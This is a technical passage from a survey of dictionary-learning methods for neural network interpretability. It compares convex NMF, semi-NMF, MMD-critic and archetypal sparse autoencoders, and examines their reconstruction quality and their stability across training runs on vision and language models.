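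The labels can also be used to compare different models, whose activations are not directly comparable. Leask and colleagues matched layers between separately trained copies of a model by counting how many text positions two dictionaries shared. This matched 88% of layers correctly for GPT-2 small and 89% for GPT-2 medium, compared with 87% and 78% for the best of the other methods they tried.

### Prototypes and criticisms

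MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced in 2016, selects prototypes whose distribution resembles that of the whole dataset, without trying to reconstruct the data from them. It requires only a measure of similarity $k(x, y)$ between data points. The method adds prototypes greedily to minimize the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the average similarity within the data, minus twice the average similarity between data and prototypes, plus the average similarity among the prototypes. The second term rewards prototypes in dense regions, and the third penalizes prototypes that are similar to one another.

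It then selects "criticisms", which are points that the prototypes represent badly. For each data point $x$, it compares the average similarity to all $n$ data points $x_i$ with the average similarity to the $m$ prototypes $p_j$:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x, p_j).$$

The prototypes underrepresent the region around $x$ when $w(x)$ is large and positive, and overrepresent it when $w(x)$ is large and negative. Criticisms are points where $w(x)$ is far from zero, and an extra term keeps them different from one another.

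For the five points used earlier, with a similarity of $e^{-\text{distance}^2/4}$, the first two prototypes are (1, 1) and (4, 0). The criticism is (0, 4), whose average similarity is 0.23 to the data but only 0.04 to the prototypes. In a dictionary of exemplars, criticisms could show a reader which activations the chosen examples leave out. However, changing how quickly similarity falls with distance can change both the prototypes and the criticisms. MMD-critic also produces no codes, so it can't break an activation into concepts.

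### Convex NMF

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, went back to averages as atoms but removed one constraint from archetypal analysis. Convex NMF minimizes the same error,

$$\|X - SCX\|_F^2, \qquad C \ge 0,\; S \ge 0,$$

and each row of $C$ sums to one, but the rows of $S$ don't have to. Reconstructions can therefore reach the whole conic hull of the atoms.

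With this change, the atoms (4, 0) and (0, 4) rebuild all five points exactly, with zero codes for (0, 0), whereas archetypal analysis needs three archetypes. The shorter atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) work just as well if the codes are four times as large, so the fit doesn't favour atoms at the edge of the data. If we subtract the mean from the five points, they surround the origin, and an exact fit needs three atoms again.

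The fitting algorithm alternates between two multiplicative updates. Let $Q = XX^\top$ hold the dot products between all pairs of data points, and split it into $Q = Q^+ - Q^-$, where $Q^+$ keeps the positive entries and $Q^-$ keeps the sizes of the negative ones. The updates are

$$S_{ik} \leftarrow S_{ik}\sqrt{\frac{[Q^+C^\top + SCQ^-C^\top]_{ik}}{[Q^-C^\top + SCQ^+C^\top]_{ik}}}, \qquad
C_{ki} \leftarrow C_{ki}\sqrt{\frac{[S^\top Q^+ + S^\top SCQ^-]_{ki}}{[S^\top Q^- + S^\top SCQ^+]_{ki}}}.$$

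An entry grows if its numerator is larger than its denominator and stops changing when the two are equal. It never becomes negative, but an entry of zero stays at zero. Ding and colleagues therefore start from k-means clusters and add 0.2 to every cluster membership. They prove that the updates never raise the error, though the result may be only a local minimum. The updates don't keep the rows of $C$ summing to one, but dividing a row by its sum and multiplying the matching column of $S$ by that sum makes the row sum to one without changing the reconstruction.

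Because codes can rescale atoms, confining atoms to the hull is a weak constraint on centered data. It limits only their length, which larger codes can offset. The lowest possible error is therefore the same as with unconstrained atoms, and any difference in practice comes from where the algorithm starts and stops.

The constraint had a visible effect on data that were not centered. Ding and colleagues fitted two atoms to seven points with five coordinates each. Convex NMF had a residual of 0.309, compared with 0.279 for semi-NMF, which leaves the atoms free. After scaling to length one, the convex NMF atoms differed from the k-means centroids by 0.08, compared with 0.53 for semi-NMF. On each of seven larger datasets, convex NMF was less accurate than semi-NMF at recovering known classes, by between 0.2 and 4.8 percentage points.

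Ding and colleagues also found that convex NMF gives sparser codes than semi-NMF, with 49% to 64% of entries non-zero compared with 82% to almost 100%, though these are still far denser than an SAE's codes. They argue that the method favors sparsity because individual data points would be the best atoms if all data points were perpendicular and equally long. But averages can do just as well in that case. For the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), a single atom at (0.5, 0.5) gives the same error as one at either point.

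Scale is a bigger obstacle. The matrix $Q$ has an entry for every pair of data points, so 100 million activations would require $10^{16}$ entries.

### k-means, NMF and semi-NMF

The atoms in k-means are averages too, but the method gives each data point only one atom. Ghorbani and colleagues used k-means in 2019 for ACE, an early method for finding concepts in image classifiers. ACE cuts images of one class into segments, runs each segment through the network and clusters the resulting activations. People then interpret each cluster by looking at its segments. This links every concept to visible examples, but a segment that shows both fur and water can belong to only one cluster. The average of a varied cluster may also resemble none of its members.

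CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and others introduced in 2023, replaces the clustering with NMF, so that an image crop can contain several concepts. It works on layers whose activations are never negative. To split a concept that is too broad, CRAFT repeats the factorization on activations from an earlier layer.

NMF doesn't require its atoms to come from the data. For the points (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3), the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) give an exact fit, even though both lie outside the data's conic hull. Using the data points (2, 1) and (1, 2) as atoms also gives an exact fit, so minimizing the error doesn't favor either pair.

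Many layers also have negative activations, which rule out NMF. Semi-NMF suits these layers better because it requires only the codes to be non-negative. Adding a constant to make every entry non-negative is a poor fix. When Ding and colleagues tried this on one dataset, the accuracy of semi-NMF fell from 59% to 50%. For given codes, semi-NMF sets the atoms to $(S^\top S)^{-1}S^\top X$, the same formula as for an unconstrained dictionary, so an atom can again be some examples minus others.

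Semi-NMF has nonetheless done well on language models. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applied it to activations inside the feed-forward blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, with 100 to 400 atoms. Each atom kept only its largest entries, so it describes a small group of neurons. A language model then named each atom's concept from the texts with the highest codes, and wrote five sentences that expressed the concept and five that did not. More than 75% of the atoms matched the sentences that expressed their concept better than those that did not. These scores were comparable to those of large public SAEs, and better than those of SAEs with the same number of atoms and training data.

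The team also amplified atoms while Llama and Gemma continued the phrase "I think that", and had a language model rate how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method that takes the average activation for sentences about the concept and subtracts the average for neutral sentences. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons shared by all the weekday atoms raised the scores (logits) of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others.

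Shafran and colleagues say that the codes show which word pieces contributed to an atom. This is only roughly true, because the codes show where the atom is active, and the factor $(S^\top S)^{-1}$ can give an example with a positive code a negative weight in the atom. The experiments stopped below 500 atoms, and the steering test compared 100 semi-NMF atoms with 100 drawn at random from much larger SAEs, so the results may not carry over to large dictionaries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. Fel and colleagues also found that older methods, including convex NMF and semi-NMF, were less accurate than SAEs on vision models.

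### The methods compared

In the table, $n$ is the number of data points, $d$ the number of dimensions and $K$ the number of atoms. Computational requirements are approximate and omit constant factors.

| Method | Constraint on atoms | Constraint on codes | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-medoids | data points | a single 1 per data point | $n^2$ distances | allows only one concept per data point |
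| Archetypoid analysis | data points | non-negative, sum to one | new codes for every swap tried | local minima, outliers |
| Simplex volume maximization | data points | non-negative, sum to one | $ndK$ | selects outliers |
| Column subset selection, by pivoted QR | data points | none | $ndK$ | a good fit doesn't show that the atoms are pure |
| Separable NMF, by successive projection | data points | non-negative, sum to at most one | $ndK$ | selects mixtures if pure examples are missing; at most $d$ atoms |
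| ITDA | data points scaled to length one | at most $L$ non-zero, any sign | $ndKL$ | an atom includes everything in its example |
| MMD-critic | data points | no codes | $n^2$ similarities | selection depends on the similarity measure |
| Archetypal analysis | averages of data points | non-negative, sum to one | $ndK$ per gradient step | local minima, outliers |
| Convex NMF | averages of data points | non-negative | $n^2d$ once, then $n^2K$ per pass | too costly for large $n$; excludes no direction on centered data |
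| k-means | cluster averages | a single 1 per data point | $ndK$ per pass | an average may resemble no member of its cluster |
| NMF | non-negative | non-negative | $ndK$ per pass | needs non-negative data; atoms may lie outside it |
| Semi-NMF | none | non-negative | $ndK$ per pass | atoms can be differences between examples |

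## Training a sparse autoencoder inside the data's convex hull

Convex NMF builds its atoms from data points but can't handle hundreds of millions of activations. The archetypal SAE (A-SAE), which Fel and colleagues developed for vision models, keeps the encoder and batch training of an ordinary SAE, which handles that many activations easily. It changes only the dictionary, whose atoms are unconstrained in an ordinary SAE but must be weighted averages of data points in an A-SAE.

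The direct way to do this would be to set $D = WA$, where each row of $W$ holds one atom's weights on all $n$ activations. As in archetypal analysis, this matrix would be enormous. DINOv2 produces more than 250 million patch activations from ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.28 million photographs, so 3,840 atoms would need nearly a trillion weights. The atoms also change at every training step, so every step would have to multiply $W$ by the whole dataset again, which defeats the purpose of training in small batches. Fel and colleagues therefore replace $A$ with a reference set $C$ of $r$ points, where $r$ is far smaller than $n$, and set

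$$D = WC.$$

$C$ now contains points, whereas in the archetypal analysis formula $SCX$ it contained weights. $W$ contains the averaging weights, which are separate from the encoder's weights.

### The procedure

1. Run the network over the dataset and record one layer's activations. Standardize them by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Run k-means. The $r$ centroids become the rows of $C$, which stays fixed from then on.
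3. Start $W$ as an identity matrix with $m$ rows and $r$ columns, so that the first atom begins at the first centroid, the second atom at the second centroid, and so on.
4. Take a batch of activations, encode them as in any SAE, keep the $k$ largest codes for each activation, and multiply the codes by $D = WC$.
5. Adjust $W$ and the encoder by gradient descent to lower the squared reconstruction error.
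6. Set any negative entries of $W$ to zero, divide each row by its sum, and return to step 4.

In step 5, an ordinary SAE would move atom $D_i$ directly against the gradient of the error $L$. Here the gradient reaches the atom's weights through the centroids:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial D_i} \cdot C_j.$$

Centroids that lie in the direction of lower error gain weight, and those in the opposite direction lose it. A centroid with zero weight can gain weight, unlike a zero entry in convex NMF, which stays at zero.

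Step 6 keeps every atom in the hull. Suppose an atom has weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 on three centroids, and a gradient step changes them to 0.75, 0.35 and −0.05. Setting the negative weight to 0 and dividing the others by their sum, 1.1, gives about 0.68, 0.32 and 0, which is a valid weighted average. The division fails if there are more atoms than reference points, because the initial identity matrix then has rows that are all zeros. Those rows need different starting values, such as random weights.

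After training, one can multiply $W$ by $C$ once and use the result like any other SAE dictionary, so the extra work is all in training. With 32,000 reference points and 768 dimensions, each atom has 32,000 trainable weights instead of 768.

The constraint applies only to the decoder, so the encoder's columns can point in any direction. An atom can therefore be an average of fur patches even though the encoder vector that determines which patches activate it isn't constrained to the data's convex hull.

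### Choosing the reference set

Fel and colleagues compared five ways of choosing $C$ on DINOv2, and k-means worked best. Three of the others were outlier-detection methods: isolation forests, the local outlier factor and one-class support vector machines. The fifth method projected the data onto its first ten principal components and took the corners of the hull in that space.

They did not test why k-means did best, but several explanations are plausible. An outlier detector scores points one at a time, so it can choose thousands of points from one region and none from another. K-means spreads its centroids over the data so that activations lie close to a centroid. The reduced hull leaves out 758 of DINOv2's 768 dimensions, and a point can be extreme in any of those but ordinary in the first ten. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the reference set from the effect of initialization,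 because atoms start at the reference points. K-means centroids are already a good dictionary for reconstruction with one atom per activation.

Using centroids shrinks the hull. For the five points (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4), (1, 1) and (2, 1), the best three centroids are (4, 0), (0, 4) and about (1, 0.67), which is the average of the three points closest to the origin. The area of the hull falls from 8 to about 4.7, and all of the loss is at the corner (0, 0). The other two corners remain because each is far enough from the other points to get its own centroid. A rare concept whose patches lie near those of more common concepts would be lost in the same way as (0, 0). With 32,000 centroids for 250 million patches, each centroid is the average of about 7,800 patches.

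Adding centroids reduces the loss but makes $W$ larger, and including every corner of the data's hull is impractical in so many dimensions.

The smaller hull matters less if the data are centered, because the constraint then limits only the atoms' length, as in convex NMF. This is also true of the centroids' hull, since k-means centroids, weighted by cluster size, average to the mean of the data. If the centroids span the whole space, an A-SAE could copy any TopK SAE exactly by using shorter atoms and larger codes. Shrinking all atoms by the same factor keeps the same $k$ codes the largest. But training may not find such a solution, because some directions may fit inside the hull only as very short atoms, which need very large codes.

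Centroids also make an atom harder to trace back to real examples, because the atom is an average of averages. Tracing it requires finding the centroids with the largest weights in its row of $W$, then looking at the patches in those clusters. The Kempner Institute's *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)*, the documentation for the team's software, suggests sampled activations as an alternative and recommends a reasonably diverse set. With sampled activations, each weight corresponds to one real patch.

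### How far atoms may leave the hull

The relaxed version, RA-SAE, adds a learned shift to each atom:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \|\Lambda_i\|_2 \le \delta \text{ for every atom } i.$$

$\Lambda$ starts at zero and trains together with $W$. At each step, any row longer than the relaxation bound $\delta$ shrinks back to length $\delta$. Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the strict A-SAE. The paper's formula bounds the squared norm of $\Lambda$ as a whole, but its code limits each row separately. With 2,000 atoms and $\delta = 1$, a bound on the sum of all squared entries would let a typical atom move by only about 0.02, while the code lets every atom move by up to 1.

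Fel and colleagues introduced the shift to recover some of what is lost by using centroids. They found that, with the shift, the SAE reconstructed DINOv2 activations as well as an unconstrained TopK SAE and remained highly stable.

Whether a given $\delta$ is small depends on how long the atoms are. If an atom's weighted average $(WC)_i$ has length $\ell$ and $\delta$ is less than $\ell$, the shift can turn the atom by at most $\arcsin(\delta/\ell)$.

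| $\delta/\ell$ | Largest possible turn | Lowest cosine similarity with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 64° | 0.44 |
| above 1 | any angle | −1 |

It is therefore worth comparing $\delta$ with the typical length of a centroid before training. If $\delta$ is larger, most atoms can point in any direction, so calling them archetypal means little. A smaller $\delta$ can still allow this, because an average of several centroids is usually shorter than the centroids themselves. After training, the length of each row of $\Lambda$ can be compared directly with the length of the same row of $WC$.

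Standardized activations with 768 coordinates have a typical length of $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28. If the centroids captured half of the variance, their typical length would be about 20, and $\delta = 1$ could turn an atom of that length by only 3°. Yet raising $\delta$ from 0.1 to 1 considerably changed how well the atoms for ConvNeXt, a convolutional image model, matched its classifier's weights, which would be surprising for such a small shift. The atoms may have been much shorter than typical activations, or the activations may not have been standardized. *Ablating Archetypes* reports that neither the public notebook nor the software library centers or standardizes the data, although the paper describes doing so.

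By default, the library sets $\delta$ to 1.0 regardless of the data's scale and turns on a learnable multiplier that lets atoms grow beyond the hull. The multiplier doesn't change which directions are available, but anyone who wants atoms to be literally inside the hull has to switch it off and set $\delta$ to zero.

### Reconstruction

Fel and colleagues trained on ImageNet activations from five image models: DINOv2, SigLIP, ConvNeXt, ResNet50 and a standard vision transformer. They used 32,000 centroids and trained for 50 passes over the data. They built the RA-SAE on a TopK SAE so that both would have the same sparsity.

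Their most detailed comparison uses DINOv2 and dictionaries of 2,000 atoms. The table shows $R^2$ as a percentage, where 0% is no better than always predicting the average activation.

| Method | Where an atom can lie | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU SAE (zeroes codes below a learned threshold) | anywhere | 89.9% |
| TopK SAE | anywhere | 89.5% |
| RA-SAE | within $\delta$ of the centroids' hull | 89.3% |
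| Original SAE (penalizes large codes) | anywhere | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | anywhere | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | in the data's hull | 55.5% |

The RA-SAE is practically tied with the TopK SAE, but this result is for fairly dense codes. About 90% of the code entries were zero, which leaves around 200 active atoms per patch. The tie might not hold for the much sparser codes that people usually try to interpret.

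Convex NMF also builds its atoms from averages of data but scores 34 points lower than the RA-SAE, so restricting atoms to the hull is unlikely to be the main reason for Convex NMF's poor result. Fel and colleagues trained both NMF methods by gradient descent with a penalty on large codes. This penalty removes some codes but also shrinks those that remain active, which may explain part of the gap. The original SAE uses the same kind of penalty and also did worse than the other SAEs.

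*Ablating Archetypes* found a small loss in $R^2$ on DINOv2 in a narrower test that used only patches from pictures of rabbits. The archetypal SAE reached 0.542, compared with 0.573 for a free TopK SAE that started from random atoms and 0.570 for a free SAE that started from the k-means centroids. These figures are much lower than those in the table, but the data and settings differ, so only comparisons within each experiment are informative.

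### A dictionary of 32,000 visual concepts

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Into the Rabbit Hull*) made the largest published use of the method, training a dictionary of 32,000 atoms for DINOv2 on 1.4 million ImageNet images. They used the strict form, without $\Lambda$, and a reference set of 128,000 centroids, so the averaging matrix had about 4.1 billion weights, while the dictionary itself had only 25 million numbers. For sparsity they used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest codes across a batch instead of a fixed number for each activation. With an average of 8 active codes per activation, $R^2$ was above 88%, close to what the smaller dictionaries achieved with about 200 active codes.

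They then asked which concepts matter for particular tasks. For each task, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier or predictor that takes DINOv2's activations as input. They ranked the concepts by multiplying each concept's average code by how well its atom aligns with the probe's weights.

For classification, the top concepts included object parts and what the team calls "Elsewhere" concepts. In a picture of a rabbit, such a concept is active on many patches, but not on those that show the rabbit. It disappears if the rabbit is removed, so it is not just a background detector. To test this, the team hid random parts of each image and ran the model 8,000 times per explanation. Hiding the animal reduced the concept's activity the most, even though the concept was active on other patches. Elsewhere concepts were among the three most important for several classes, including rabbits, foxes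 and cats.

Fel and colleagues interpret this as a learned negation, roughly "the object exists, but not here". A more modest reading is that DINOv2's attention layers, which move information between patches, copy the fact that a rabbit is present to the rest of the image. This could help the classifier, which averages over all patches, detect a partly hidden rabbit.

Elsewhere concepts show a limit of tying atoms to real examples. The patches that activate such an atom most strongly may show grass or a wall, so a person who looked only at them would probably name the concept after the background. Confining the atom to the hull of real activations doesn't prevent this mistake, because an activation contains information from the whole image, and the patch at that position shows only part of it.

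The other tasks relied on different concepts. For segmentation, which assigns each part of an image to an object, the top 50 concepts all followed outlines, such as the edges of ears, towers or sea urchin spines. For depth estimation, the team altered images in five ways, for example by blurring shadows or warping perspective, and measured how the 100 most relevant concepts responded. The concepts fell into three main groups, responding to perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine texture, though many had mixed responses. DINOv2 learned these cues without being trained on depth.

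Some concepts were active only on particular kinds of token. Besides image patches, this version of DINOv2 processes one summary token and four "register" tokens, which don't correspond to any location. Hundreds of concepts were active only on the registers, and those the team inspected tracked properties of the whole image, such as motion blur, lighting and lens distortion. Only one concept was exclusive to the summary token. Three others were active across the entire dataset and encoded whether a patch was on the left, right or bottom of the image.

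The dictionary also contained pairs of atoms that pointed in nearly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. The line segment between two such atoms passes through the origin or very close to it, and the hull contains that segment, so the hull must also contain the origin or pass very close to it. This suggests that the constraint excluded few directions here, as expected with centered data.

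An earlier 16,000-atom RA-SAE dictionary, from the original archetypal SAE work, contained some very specific concepts. One was active on barbers but not on their clients, another on dogs' shadows and a third on petal edges. In an accompanying blog post, Fel and colleagues also describe a cluster for spatial relations such as "bottom of" and "left of". For rabbits, the RA-SAE had separate concepts for ears, faces and paws, while a TopK SAE tended to merge them. The team selected these examples by hand, so they don't show how often the RA-SAE gives cleaner concepts. The study of the 32,000-atom dictionary compares its geometry only with random vectors and with vectors spread as far apart as possible, so it doesn't show whether an unconstrained SAE would have found the same concepts.

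### Language and multimodal models

Published applications outside vision are still scarce. The most informative is the language-model test in *Ablating Archetypes*, on activations from the sixth layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. There the constraint had a much higher price than in DINOv2:

| SAE for Pythia-160m | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Free atoms, random start | 0.937 |
| Free atoms, started from centroids | 0.914 |
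| Archetypal | 0.758 |

Most of the loss disappeared when the constraint was removed but the starting atoms were kept, so the starting atoms were not the main cause. The activations in this test were centered, so an archetypal SAE could in principle have copied an unconstrained one. The loss therefore probably comes from training, which did not find a good dictionary even though the hull contained one. *Ablating Archetypes* instead treats the loss as the normal result of restricting which dictionaries are allowed.

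Tuning the settings might narrow the gap, since the test used values from the vision code unchanged. The reference set is an obvious setting to change. In a related experiment on the same layer, *Ablating Archetypes* used 4,096 centroids for 4,096 atoms, whereas the DINOv2 benchmark used 16 centroids per atom. The 4,096 centroids came from 500,000 tokens, so a concept that appears once in a million tokens would probably be missing.

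For language models, *Ablating Archetypes* argues against dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, because the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, are arbitrary. Such rescaling preserves which points are weighted averages of which others, but it changes how k-means groups the activations, how much each coordinate's errors count, and which shifts $\delta$ permits. Subtracting the mean doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates and is enough to put the origin inside the hull.

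There is even less evidence for multimodal models. The five models in the original experiments included SigLIP, which learns from images paired with text, but the experiments used only its image encoder. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) compared five dictionary-learning methods on four vision-language models, including CLIP and SigLIP, and chose a BatchTopK SAE for the rest of its experiments based on accuracy and sparsity.

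## Testing whether a dictionary is stable across training runs

Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal SAE mainly to make dictionaries agree from one training run to the next, and it scored very well on their test. Whether that score can be attributed to the hull constraint depends on how one measures agreement between runs and on whether the runs were independent.

### Scoring the agreement between two dictionaries

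Two runs can learn the same atoms in a different order, so a score has to pair the atoms up first. For dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ with $m$ atoms each, all scaled to length one, the usual stability score is

$$\mathrm{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_i \cdot D'_{\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The dot product of two atoms of length one is their cosine similarity, so this is the mean cosine after optimal matching. A standard routine called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing. Some papers report one minus the score as a distance, where 0 means that the dictionaries are identical.

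Suppose one run finds the atoms (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The cosines are:

| | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(1, 0)** | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| **(0.8, 0.6)** | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **(0, 1)** | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |

The best pairing runs down the diagonal and scores (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3, or 0.73. It doesn't match the two atoms that recur exactly with their copies, because that would leave (1, 0) paired with (−0.6, 0.8) and lower the mean to 0.47.

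Other scores give different numbers for the same two dictionaries. If we match each atom in the first run to its nearest neighbour in the second, and let two atoms share a neighbour, the mean is 0.93. If the score ignores minus signs, it is 0.87, because the exact copies can pair up and the leftover pair counts as 0.6. Fel and colleagues' formula allows sign flips, which is questionable for an SAE. An SAE's codes can't be negative, so opposite atoms stand for different concepts, like the white and black shirts in DINOv2.

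A mean also doesn't show how agreement varies across atoms. A score of 0.5 could mean that half of the atoms recur exactly and the rest are unrelated, or that every atom recurs approximately. Either way, 0.5 is well above chance, since for 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest neighbour in another random set has a cosine of about 0.13.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, therefore count shared atoms instead. They match the atoms of two SAEs twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. An atom is shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. They found that most atoms' optimal partner is their nearest neighbour, so the choice between optimal matching and nearest-neighbour matching matters less in practice than in the three-atom example.

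### How much ordinary SAEs disagree

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on Pythia-160m, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The runs differed only in their random starting weights, but they shared just 42% of their atoms. SAEs with 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The cosines between paired atoms fell into two groups, one of close matches and one of nearly unrelated pairs. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of a run's atoms had no counterpart in any other run. Some of these atoms had clear meanings, so a single run misses some interpretable concepts.

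Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Position*. Their TopK SAEs for the same model reached a mean cosine of 0.80, ignoring signs. But they chose the settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable result than to a typical one. They also used half as many atoms, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries overlap more.

Common concepts were much more stable than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' data, atoms active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active atoms. Pairs with higher cosines also had more similar meanings. A language model compared automatically generated descriptions of matched atoms and rated their similarity at 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with cosines above 0.58, but only 1.7 for pairs with cosines below about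 0.11.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measured how often each atom reappears across training runs by training 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starts. About 52% of atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10%, the unstable atoms, reappeared in at most 5%. Training on 10 billion tokens lowered the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off. The unstable atoms were active less often, tended to respond to things like punctuation and word fragments, and contributed much less to reconstruction.

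An SAE can reconstruct activations well before its atoms are stable. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its atoms met Paulo and Belrose's criterion for being shared. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

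Low agreement doesn't always mean a dictionary is wrong. Song and colleagues made artificial data from 80 known concepts and trained SAEs with 160 atoms. Each SAE recovered the concepts well, with a mean cosine of 0.95, but two runs agreed at only 0.77 because they used their spare atoms differently.

High agreement between runs can still be useful evidence. When *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* repeated its test on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned no concepts, most of the stable atoms disappeared. Automated interpretability scores stayed high for many of the atoms, so they would not have revealed that the model had learned no concepts. But agreement is informative only when the runs could have produced different dictionaries, which is a problem for the archetypal results.

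### The archetypal scores and the stability bound

Fel and colleagues compared four runs of each method on DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms per dictionary. Stable rank and coherence describe how the atoms in a single dictionary are arranged, and they become relevant when the data's average is taken into account.

| Method | Stability | Stable rank | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 128.0 | 0.560 |
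| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 141.6 | 0.728 |
| Original SAE | 0.710 | 86.8 | 0.838 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 5.4 | 0.999 |
| RA-SAE | 0.927 | 5.9 | 0.973 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 6.7 | 0.999 |

The RA-SAE is as stable as the older factorization methods, and it reconstructs activations about as well as a TopK SAE. But semi-NMF, whose atoms can lie anywhere, scores 0.925 for stability, so a dictionary can score above 0.9 without the hull constraint.

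Fel and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Let $A$ and $A'$ be two sets of activations that differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and let $W$ and $W'$ hold the averaging weights from two runs. They prove that

$$\|WA - W'A'\|_F \le \sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{m}\,\min(\|A\|_F, \|A'\|_F).$$

Only the first term shrinks as the datasets become more alike, so the bound is still $2\sqrt{m}\,\|A\|_F$ when they are identical. In the proof, the second term comes from letting $W$ and $W'$ differ as much as any two sets of weights can. Two runs on the same data could therefore arrive at completely different points in the hull and still satisfy the bound.

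The bound is also looser than the one that follows from the hull alone. No point in the hull is farther from the origin than the longest activation, so if that activation has length $R$, two archetypal dictionaries can't differ by more than $2\sqrt{m}\,R$. $\|A\|_F$ combines the lengths of all 250 million activations, so it is typically thousands of times larger than $R$. Ordinary SAEs with atoms of length one have a similar bound of $2\sqrt{m}$. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect archetypal runs to agree more than ordinary ones, and the evidence for their stability comes only from the experiments.

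### What happens without the shared start

In June 2026, *Ablating Archetypes* argued that those experiments didn't test what they seemed to test. It distinguishes stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, which is convergence during training from different starting dictionaries. Stability alone is easy to get, because two runs that use the same random seed for everything will agree perfectly, whether or not they have learned anything about the data.

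Because an archetypal SAE's atoms start at the k-means centroids, two runs with the same centroids begin training with identical dictionaries. The runs differ only in the encoder's starting weights and the order of the data. The ordinary SAEs they were compared with started from different random atoms. Paulo and Belrose also gave each run its own random start but kept the order of the data the same, as did Song and colleagues.

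*Ablating Archetypes* separated the effect of the constraint from the effect of the starting point. It used the same tests on DINOv2 rabbit patches and Pythia-160m that measured the constraint's effect on reconstruction, with centered data and 20 training passes. The table shows the distance between two runs, so lower numbers mean better agreement.

| SAE and starting dictionary | DINOv2 | Pythia-160m |
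|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared k-means start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary TopK SAE, shared k-means start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

An ordinary SAE with the archetypal SAE's k-means start was more stable than the archetypal SAE itself. Since removing the constraint increased stability, the constraint can't explain the archetypal SAE's advantage over the random start in these tests. *Ablating Archetypes* also lists a fourth condition, an archetypal SAE with the constraint switched off. Its results exactly matched those of the ordinary SAE with the k-means start, but the two run the same computation, so the match is a check on the code and not additional evidence.

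The figure of 0.068 is not evidence of stabilization either, since those runs also began from the same dictionary. It does suggest that starting each run from the same dictionary could help anyone who only wants labels to carry over when they retrain an SAE. On the DINOv2 patches, the k-means start barely worsened reconstruction.

A second experiment tested stabilization directly, using SAEs with 4,096 atoms trained on 50 million tokens of Pythia-160m activations. The average distance from each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run was measured during training. Two ordinary SAEs with different random starts began far apart and ended at a distance of about 0.17. Two archetypal SAEs with random starts went from about 0.88 to 0.35, so they also converged, but more slowly. Two archetypal SAEs with the usual k-means start stayed at a distance of zero because they began with the same atoms.

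The slower convergence is less surprising because the hull excludes no direction on centered data. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to the archetypal SAE. *Ablating Archetypes* randomized the averaging weights, and if it spread them over many of the 4,096 centroids, each atom would have started as a short vector near the middle of the hull, which is a poor initialization. A better test would start the atoms at a different random selection of centroids in each run. On the other hand, both archetypal runs used the same centroids, which should have helped them agree.

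The experiments have other limits. The image experiment covers a single class, the language experiment covers one layer of one small model, and the settings are untuned defaults. Each distance is measured between just two runs, and the test with random archetypal starts covers only the language model. The work also comes from the team behind aligned training, a competing remedy. Most importantly, it doesn't repeat the full ImageNet benchmark that produced the 0.927. That benchmark used 16 centroids per atom, so the constraint might have a larger effect there.

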